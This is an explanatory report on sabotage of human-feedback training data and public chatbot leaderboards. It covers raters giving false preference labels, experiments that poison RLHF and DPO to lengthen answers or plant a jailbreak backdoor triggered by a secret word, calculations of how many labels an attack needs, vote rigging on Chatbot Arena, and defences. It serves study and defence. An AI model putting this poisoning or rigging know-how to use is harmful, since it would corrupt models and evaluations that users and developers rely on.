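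Raters are most likely to try to steer a model when a few of them supply many of the labels and expect to use the model themselves. The hospitals that Sun and colleagues describe fit this description, and the provider also announces the rules before the hospitals report their preferences. Volunteer projects in less common languages fit it too, such as those in Aya where a few contributors produced much of the data.

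Ordinary users of a chatbot also have a stake in how it behaves, and they are harder to deter than contractors because a developer can't withhold pay from anonymous, unpaid users. Cai and Li point out that most research on rater incentives assumes a pool of contracted professionals. A single user has little influence on a popular chatbot, but an organised campaign could have much more, particularly on a political question that few other users ask about.

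## Raters who deliberately give false ratings

Some raters give false ratings to make a model suit particular people. Others choose the answer they think is worse, knowing the developer will record it as the better one. They may do this for fun, to make the model worse in general, or to plant a particular behaviour in it, such as disparaging one company's products. Researchers use the word "poisoning" for inserting false labels into training data to change what a model learns.

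A rater's aim affects how easy they are to catch. Someone who is only amusing themselves will probably pick rude or absurd answers and soon lose interest. Someone who wants a worse model has a reason to give false labels on every subject, so their whole record looks bad. But someone who wants to plant a particular behaviour in the model needs to give false labels only on comparisons that involve that behaviour, and can rate everything else honestly.

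### The evidence that they exist

The most direct evidence comes from one contractor who had helped train models for various AI companies. Cox interviewed the contractor for the September 2026 article about people removed from OpenAI projects for using AI. The contractor said they sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage the training, and otherwise paid no attention and chose at random. They weren't sure it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

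One anonymous account can't show how common such raters are, but if it is accurate, it suggests that some companies check ratings very little. Suppose this rater picked the worse answer half of the time and flipped a coin the other half. On gold questions that careful raters get right 95% of the time, they would score about 28% (0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 50%), well below the 50% expected from flipping a coin every time. Checking their answers to 10 or 20 gold questions would usually have exposed them.

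Members of the public have also tried to teach chatbots bad behaviour, most famously Microsoft's Tay in 2016. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examined what people wrote to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the public. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the messages to be poor, for example because they were off-topic or nonsensical. About 42% of the poor messages, or 13% of all messages, were rude or inappropriate. But people who insult a chatbot don't necessarily give false ratings, and the dataset contained no ratings by the users.

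### Separating trolls from helpful users

Ju and colleagues simulated users to test ways of catching false labels. They took short messages already correctly labelled as safe or unsafe and assigned about ten to each simulated user. Half of the users were trolls, who mislabelled messages according to a fixed pattern. They then trained a small classifier on 200 of the users' labels and measured its error rate on new messages, giving safe and unsafe messages equal weight.

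They compared several filters. One trains models on part of the data, predicts the labels in the rest, and deletes every label that differs from the prediction. Another first deletes all labels from users whose labels differ from the predictions too often, then deletes any remaining labels that differ. The last column of the table shows what the error rate would be if the developer could identify the trolls' false labels perfectly.

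| Simulated users mixed with helpful ones | No filter | Filter labels | Filter users and labels | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (everyone is helpful) | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Troll: reverses 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master troll: does the same on messages that are hard to judge | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy troll: labels 80% of messages at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
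| Safe troll: calls everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe troll: calls everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight troll: submits only disguised unsafe messages and calls them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record helped against most trolls, because someone who gives one false label is likely to give more. But removing suspicious users without also filtering individual labels worked less well. Against the ordinary troll, it left an error rate of 23%, which was worse than filtering labels alone. This troll labels one message in five correctly, and removing the user loses those labels too. In the same test, only 54% of the labels deleted by the filter that combined both methods were false.

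Every filter failed against the gaslight troll, and most made matters worse. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of disguised unsafe messages. A filter cannot learn from such data that the troll's labels are wrong. Developers face the same problem with any subject where saboteurs supply most of the labels.

These results come from tiny datasets in which half of the users were trolls, far more than one would expect among paid raters. The users also judged single messages rather than pairs of answers. On 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3, a method that considered the user's other messages again identified bad messages more accurately than one that judged each message separately.

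### What a few false labels can do

Saboteurs who spread false ratings across a whole dataset have very little effect. If they reverse 1% of the labels at random, an 80% preference becomes 79.4% (0.99 × 80% + 0.01 × 20%). Raters who flip a coin on 2% of comparisons do the same harm. Ordinary carelessness is probably a much bigger problem in many projects, so the contractor was right to doubt that their labels mattered much.

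A rater who gives false labels on only one subject is harder to notice and can do more damage there. Suppose a rater would agree with an expert on 75% of comparisons if they labeled honestly. If they reverse 5% of their labels, all on questions about one car maker, they agree with the expert on 25% of those. Their overall agreement falls to 72.5% (0.95 × 75% + 0.05 × 25%).

If the developer checks 1,000 of the saboteur's labels and sets the pass mark so that 5% of honest raters fail, the saboteur will still pass about 43% of the time. The developer would need to check about 3,350 labels to reduce that to 5% while still failing only 5% of honest raters.

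Suppose the saboteur supplied 1,000 of the dataset's 40,000 labels. Their 50 false labels are 0.125% of the total. But if the dataset has only 200 labels about the car maker, the false ones are a quarter of those, and they reduce an 80% preference on the subject to 65%. Two such raters would reduce it to 50%, and three would reverse it, even though less than 0.4% of all the labels would be false.

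### Experiments that planted a behaviour

Researchers have altered labels themselves to test how many false ones it takes to change a model. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model write longer answers, which cost more because companies commonly charge by length. Their method, RankPoison, reversed 5% of the labels in a publicly available safety dataset, which they then used to train a 7-billion-parameter model with RLHF.

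For 73% of prompts, the model gave longer answers than a model trained on the original labels, and its answers were 36% longer on average. When the researchers chose the same number of labels less selectively, the answers were longer for only 57% of prompts. The reward model's accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones fell by one percentage point, so a developer who checked only that figure would probably have missed the attack. But the trained model gave harmful answers 9.9% of the time, instead of 7.4%.

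In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret word. The word was meant to make the model obey harmful requests that it would normally refuse.

A small share of false labels was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the secret word was present, a reward model trained on the original labels scored the safe answer higher 73% of the time. With 0.5% of the labels false, that fell to 42.5%, so the reward model usually scored the harmful answer higher. With 10% false, it fell to 27%, so the first 0.5% caused about two thirds of the total drop. On prompts without the word, accuracy stayed at about 74% throughout.

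Getting the chatbot itself to misbehave was much harder. The backdoor survived reinforcement learning only when about 5% of the labels were false, unless the researchers trained for twice as long or limited the attack to a single harmful topic. With either change it survived at 3%, but it was then weaker or rarely worked on other topics. In this dataset, 5% is about 2,100 labels. If each rater contributed 25 labels, as Nvidia's did, an attack of that size would take about 85 conspirators.

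Rando and Tramèr think such a high share is probably impractical. They suggest that RLHF is robust to false labels because it must already work despite frequent disagreement between honest raters.

Direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, may be easier to attack. *SAFER* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which falsifying 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained this way. The two experiments differed in other respects, so the comparison doesn't prove that the training method was responsible. PoisonBench, another 2024 project, tested a wide range of models and found that small amounts of false preference data had disproportionately large effects, according to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025).

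Ordinary users are a concern as well as paid raters. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that users can abuse a chatbot's feedback system to change what it tells other people.

### How many false labels an attacker needs in theory

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many invented comparisons an attacker must add to a dataset to impose a chosen behaviour. It assumes an unrealistically powerful attacker, who knows everything about the training and can invent any pair of answers. Even for this attacker, the number required grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset, according to the summary in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). The theory also suggests that when the attacker wants a drastic change, direct preference optimisation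 keeps a model closer to its starting point than RLHF does. The 0.5% experiment gives the opposite impression, though a backdoor may not count as a drastic change if the model otherwise behaves normally.

Yang and colleagues themselves studied an attacker who can't add comparisons and can only reverse existing labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that this is the most realistic case, because raters usually judge answers that someone else has chosen. In a simplified model of direct preference optimisation, reversing one label shifts the training by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. This gives a minimum for the number of labels an attacker has to reverse:

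number of reversed labels ≥ g / (2β)

Here g measures how strongly the honest labels would pull the model away from the behaviour the attacker wants, and β is a training setting that limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. Each reversed label can cancel at most 2β of that pull, so if g is 100 and β is 0.1, the attacker has to reverse at least 500 labels. A developer can use this minimum to rule out some attacks, but the number actually needed may be much higher, and for some behaviours no set of reversals will work.

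The subject matters in the formula because g is large when honest raters have labelled thousands of comparisons that bear on a behaviour, and can be close to zero when they have labelled almost none.

### Whether a large chatbot would be as vulnerable

None of these experiments involved real saboteurs. RankPoison searches the whole dataset for labels to reverse, while a rater sees only their own comparisons. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the attacker wrote prompts as well as labels, that nobody checked the labels, and that the developer used the same prompts in both stages of training. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters. Developers of the strongest models today combine several kinds of human and AI feedback, which probably reduces the effect of each false label.

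However, 5% is not necessarily a safe limit. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* describes how to match a known attack's effect on the reward model using fewer false labels. Models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters were about equally vulnerable, so there is no sign that size alone protects a model.

The largest uncertainty is whether an attacker needs a certain share of the labels or a certain number. In a dataset of ten million labels, 2,100 false ones might still be enough to plant the backdoor if the number matters, but if the share matters it would take 500,000, which only the largest conspiracies could supply. The backdoor experiment can't settle this because it didn't vary the size of the dataset. Hillel and colleagues did, and found that the number of false examples mattered more than the share. But their main results were for a model with 7 billion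 parameters choosing between two given answers, and the effect was much weaker in most open-ended answers.

These findings are compatible if honest labels protect a model mainly on the subjects they cover. In the earlier example, adding a million honest labels about cooking wouldn't change the split on the car maker, but adding 1,000 honest labels about the car maker would restore it almost completely. An attacker would then need a large share of the labels to change a chatbot's general character, but only a small number to change its answers on an obscure subject.

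A lone saboteur is therefore very unlikely to make a large chatbot noticeably worse. A more serious risk is that someone might plant a narrow behaviour on a subject that few honest raters cover. This remains unproven for the largest systems because outsiders can't test commercial developers' safeguards.

### Defences

The simplest defence is to limit how many labels any one rater can supply, both on each subject and in the whole dataset. If each rater could supply at most five of the 200 labels about the car maker, one saboteur would lower the 80% preference to 78.5% instead of 65%. But this requires at least 40 raters who know the subject, and they may be impossible to find for a rare language or a specialised branch of medicine. Saboteurs can also evade the limit by opening several accounts, so the developer needs identity checks too.

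Developers can also stop raters from choosing what they rate. In the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, the person who wrote each prompt also judged the answers to it. They point out that having different people do the two jobs could make an attack harder. Assigning comparisons at random also makes it harder for conspirators to rate the same ones.

When several raters judge each comparison, a saboteur has to outvote the others. If saboteurs supply 1% of the labels and the developer assigns three raters to each comparison at random, only about 0.03% of comparisons will have two or more saboteurs. A single saboteur can still decide the result when the two honest raters disagree.

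| Honest raters who prefer answer A | Number of raters | Chance that A wins if all are honest | Chance that A wins with one saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 90% | 64% |
| 80% | 5 | 94% | 82% |
| 95% | 3 | 99% | 90% |

Extra raters therefore protect against false ratings better when one answer is clearly better than when the two are close. They also multiply the cost, so a developer might use them only for subjects where a false label could do the most harm.

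Checking each subject separately makes selective sabotage much easier to find. Suppose the developer divides a rater's labels into 20 subjects, has an expert check 20 labels in each, and flags anyone who agrees with the expert on eight or fewer in any subject. This test would catch the saboteur from the earlier example about 96% of the time and flag about 2% of honest raters. It takes 400 checks instead of 3,350. But it works only if the saboteur's target closely matches one of the developer's subjects. If the false labels about the car maker were scattered among hundreds of honest ones about transport, the test would probably miss them.

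A flag isn't proof of sabotage either. If ten of 1,000 raters were saboteurs, the test would flag about ten saboteurs and 18 honest raters. An honest rater with strong views on one subject could also fail, so the developer should check a flagged rater's other labels and ask for their reasons before accusing them. Flipping reversed labels, as described earlier, doesn't help with a rater who lies only occasionally.

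Once a developer has identified a saboteur, it has to find and remove their labels. This is straightforward if it stored the rater, date and batch with each label, but impossible if it kept only the majority's choice. *SAFER* describes a way to trace labels from the trained reward model. It breaks the model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, then looks for the preference labels that affect the safety-related features. This could point to suspicious labels even when the rater's overall record looks normal.

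Some researchers try to make training more resistant to sabotage. The robust methods described earlier mostly deal with random errors, and a saboteur's errors aren't random. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a version of direct preference optimisation designed to withstand a limited number of deliberately reversed labels. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) aims to prove a limit on the harm done by an attacker, even one who adapts during training. Its test on preference data used a very simple reward model, so it doesn't yet guarantee such a limit for a chatbot.

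Testing a model before release can catch what the other defences missed, but only if the tests cover the affected behaviour. A developer would have noticed the effect of RankPoison immediately by measuring the length of answers, but hardly at all by measuring the reward model's accuracy. For a subject where sabotage seems likely, the developer can train a second model without the labels from a doubtful source and compare the two models' answers.

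Backdoors are the hardest to find this way, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the secret word, and nobody can test every possible word. To guard against them, developers have to rely more on controlling who supplies the labels and on examining the data before training.

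## Public votes on chatbot leaderboards

Anyone can vote on a public leaderboard, including people who work for the companies whose models it ranks, whereas a developer who collects labels for training can choose who supplies them. The largest such leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, which university researchers opened in April 2023. It became a company called LMArena in 2025 and later shortened its name to Arena.

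A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two models chosen by the platform, shown as A and B. They vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and only then see the models' names (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Nobody pays them to vote. They can use models on the site for free without voting, so free access is not really a reward for a vote. For a curious visitor, the immediate reward is learning which models wrote the answers, and any of the four votes reveals this.

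### How votes become a ranking

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but gives one score to each model instead of one to each answer. It finds the scores that best fit all the votes, counting a tie as half a win for each model. It then converts them to a scale like the one used in chess, on which a 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of the time.

Small leads take many votes to establish. With 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a model's win rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, or 22 points on the scale. To show that a 10-point lead isn't luck, the platform would need about 4,600 votes between the two models, although votes on other pairs help too.

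According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard, and usually gets more. Arena counts only votes cast while the models' names are hidden, according to its *FAQ*.

### Who gains from a high place

Chatbot Arena collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people in its first nine months (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The total had passed three million by May 2025, according to Verdict's *Chatbot Arena secures $100m to enhance AI platform* (2025). LMArena, the company behind the site, then collected another 50 million votes by January 2026 across text, images, video and other formats, as it announced in *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*. By October 2026 the company claimed tens of millions of visitors a month and had raised $200 million at a valuation of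 $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

A high place on a leaderboard is good publicity for a developer. Google's chief scientist, for instance, cited one as evidence that a new model was a success. Arena also earns money from the companies it ranks. In a press release, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs it works with, and said it earned its revenue from paid evaluations for labs and other businesses. Its chief executive told The Next Web (2026) that it competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply paid raters.

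This is a conflict of interest, but none of these sources gives evidence that Arena has changed a ranking to please a customer. Arena publishes its ranking software and a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check part of the calculation.

### How far voters agree with experts

To test the votes, Chiang and colleagues randomly sampled comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models, and had graduate students judge them again. These experts didn't know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per comparison. The original voters agreed with them 73% to 83% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 79% of the time in one set of comparisons and 90% in the other.

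Chiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the votes are of good quality, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because GPT-4 Turbo usually won. Against Llama 2 13B, voters favoured it 81.2% of the time and the first expert 89.4%. Two people choosing at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time, yet the voters and this expert agreed only 72.8% of the time. The calculation is approximate because it ignores ties, but it suggests that the voters and the expert rarely agreed on the cases where GPT-4 Turbo did not win.

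A ranking can still be right when some votes are wrong. The voters and the experts put the same model first, though the voters understated its lead. By the earlier formula, a careful share η between 67% and 85% would produce the same result. Chiang and colleagues mostly blame mistakes and overlooked factual errors, which would have a similar effect.

### Careless, dishonest and arbitrary votes

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) examined three kinds of doubtful vote in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*. They used 55,000 comparisons that the platform had released, covering 64 models, and treated the resulting ranking as correct.

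Apathetic voters don't care about the result and click at random. The researchers replaced some votes with random ones and tracked three models. They then did the same with adversarial votes, cast by someone who always supports one model.

| Model | Original place | With 10% random votes | With 10% votes for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 34 | 28 |
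| Mistral 7B | 36 | 41 | 29 |

Random votes moved two of the three models by five places, one up and one down. On average, random errors should narrow the gaps between models without changing their order, so these moves are probably due to chance. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, and Llama 2 13B fell two places with 5% random votes but rose five with 10%. Zhao and colleagues could not estimate how many of Arena's real votes are careless.

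Arbitrary votes come from honest disagreement about what makes a good answer. To study these, the researchers recruited four computer science students who were interested in the subject, gave them unlimited time and let them ask questions. The students judged answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. They rated the thesis, organisation, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style separately, which should be easier than making a single overall choice, as Arena voters do. Their agreement was still very low, with kappas between −0.12 and 0.27.

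A platform that removed voters for disagreeing with others would therefore risk removing people like these students. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing how each voter ranks the models overall, because people who differ on single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. That requires many votes from each person, and voters averaged fewer than three each in the platform's first nine months. Zhao and colleagues also argue that split votes are useful evidence, since they can show that two models are equally good at a task.

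### The test for unusual voters

Since gold questions are hard to use on visitors who write their own prompts, Chiang and colleagues designed a test that compares each voter with earlier ones. Suppose 99 people have already compared models X and Y, and 14 of them preferred Y. Leaving ties aside, the test works as follows:

1. When someone new votes for Y, count the earlier votes for Y, add one, and divide by the number of earlier votes plus one. This gives 15/100, or 0.15. A low number means an unusual vote.
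2. Take the natural logarithm of this number and multiply it by −2, which gives 3.79.
3. Add up these results over all the person's votes.
4. At five random points in their first 100 votes, compare the total with a threshold that ordinary voters should rarely reach. The random timing makes it harder for someone to behave well only when the platform is checking.

Under the stricter of the two settings tested, the threshold after ten votes is 35.0. A voter who chose the unpopular model in ten contests like this one would reach 37.9, so the platform would flag them.

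The test is poor at catching people who click at random. In this example, a vote for X gets a value of 1 in the first step and adds nothing to the total. A person who flips a coin would therefore average 1.9 per vote, below the threshold, which is always above 2 per vote. The published formula also treats the two models differently, since a vote for the first model in a pair adds nothing even if few others prefer it.

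Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 people who had plainly misused the site, for example by typing "hi" a hundred times, and 25 ordinary voters. At the stricter setting, it flagged 14 people, 13 of them correctly, but missed the other 12 misusers, who behaved normally some of the time. Since the researchers had chosen people whose prompts made the misuse obvious, the test would probably do worse against someone who typed sensible prompts. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, adopted the same method.

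### Rigging the vote

Hiding the models' names protects the ranking only if voters can't recognise a model from its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that simple software could identify a chosen model's answers more than 95% of the time. They then simulated an attack on an offline copy of the leaderboard.

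Roughly a thousand false votes were enough to change the ranking. Moving the second-ranked model to first place took 696 votes, and moving the fifth-ranked model there took 3,127. But the attacker could vote usefully only when the chosen model appeared, so these attacks needed about 45,000 and 206,000 prompts respectively. Limiting how much one person can use the site therefore makes such an attack much harder.

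*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can raise a model's rank without waiting for that model to appear in a comparison. Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also affect the chosen model's rank. In simulations based on 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred false votes could improve a model's rank. One model rose 15 places in a longer attack, but only one place in a similar simulation with about 27,000 ordinary votes.

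False votes change a model's rating much less when it already has many honest votes. Suppose a new model has 1,000 votes and wins half of its contests against equal opponents. If 100 people then vote for it dishonestly, its win rate rises to 54.5% and its rating rises by about 32 points. If it already had 20,000 votes, the same 100 would add less than two points. Arena's growth therefore protects established models much better than new ones.

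Both teams warned the platform in 2024. The platform already had software to block bots, the test for unusual voters and limits on use. It began adding logins and stronger checks that a visitor is human, working with Huang, Nasr and colleagues. The researchers estimate that these measures make an attack substantially more expensive. A determined group can still attack by using many real accounts. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues got a program past the bot checks on the live site and had it vote only for ties to avoid distorting the ranking.

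At the time of the Huang and Nasr study, the platform said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. This is mildly reassuring, but the platform would not have noticed a successful attack. Arena now tells visitors they can submit as many votes as they like, and its FAQ lists no limits.

### How few votes decide the top places

First place can depend on very few votes, even when none are false. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the whole ranking to confirm the change.

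| Leaderboard | Votes | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena (images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (websites) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (expert raters) | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. In those votes, it had lost to the models in 43rd and 45th place. An unexpected result like these changes a Bradley–Terry score more than an expected one. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

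Another AI model judged the two votes untypical, but the voters may have had good reasons for them. The result mainly shows that the two versions were almost tied. The researchers chose the most influential votes to remove, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader. They also tested basketball results, where removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's rankings are more robust to removing votes because it uses expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions. It also includes only six models, so the gaps between them may simply be larger. When AI judges replaced people on Chatbot Arena, removing nine votes was enough to change the ranking, so the problem isn't limited to human voters.

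One remedy is to show a range of possible ranks beside each model's position, as Arena's leaderboard does, according to its help page (Arena, 2026). Readers who care only about first place may ignore the range. Huang, Shen and colleagues found that a few votes could also change rankings that allow for uncertainty. They recommend asking voters how confident they are, dropping prompts that don't distinguish between models, and sending specialised questions to people who understand them. Confidence ratings would help with sincere voters, but someone trying to promote a model could claim to be certain.

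### Testing many versions and publishing one

A developer can also benefit from luck in honest votes. Arena lets developers test several unreleased versions of a model under code names before choosing one to release. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, each with 1,000 votes against equal opponents, the luckiest will on average win about 52.4% of its contests and appear 17 points better than it is.

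*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 critique by Singh and colleagues, objected that private testing let large companies report only their best results. Arena replied that the bias from choosing the best version disappears quickly, and promised to state that every developer may test several versions. Under its current rules, the score of a model tested this way remains preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. In the example, these new votes would move the lucky version's score back towards its true value.

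Fresh votes don't help if a developer has tuned a model to win them. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 on Arena that differed from the one it released. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests, added the public version to the site and tightened its rules. A developer must now confirm in writing that a model it tests on Arena shortly before release is identical to the one it will release. Developers can still tune the released model to please voters, and Arena gives them the conversations from their private tests, which can show them what voters like.
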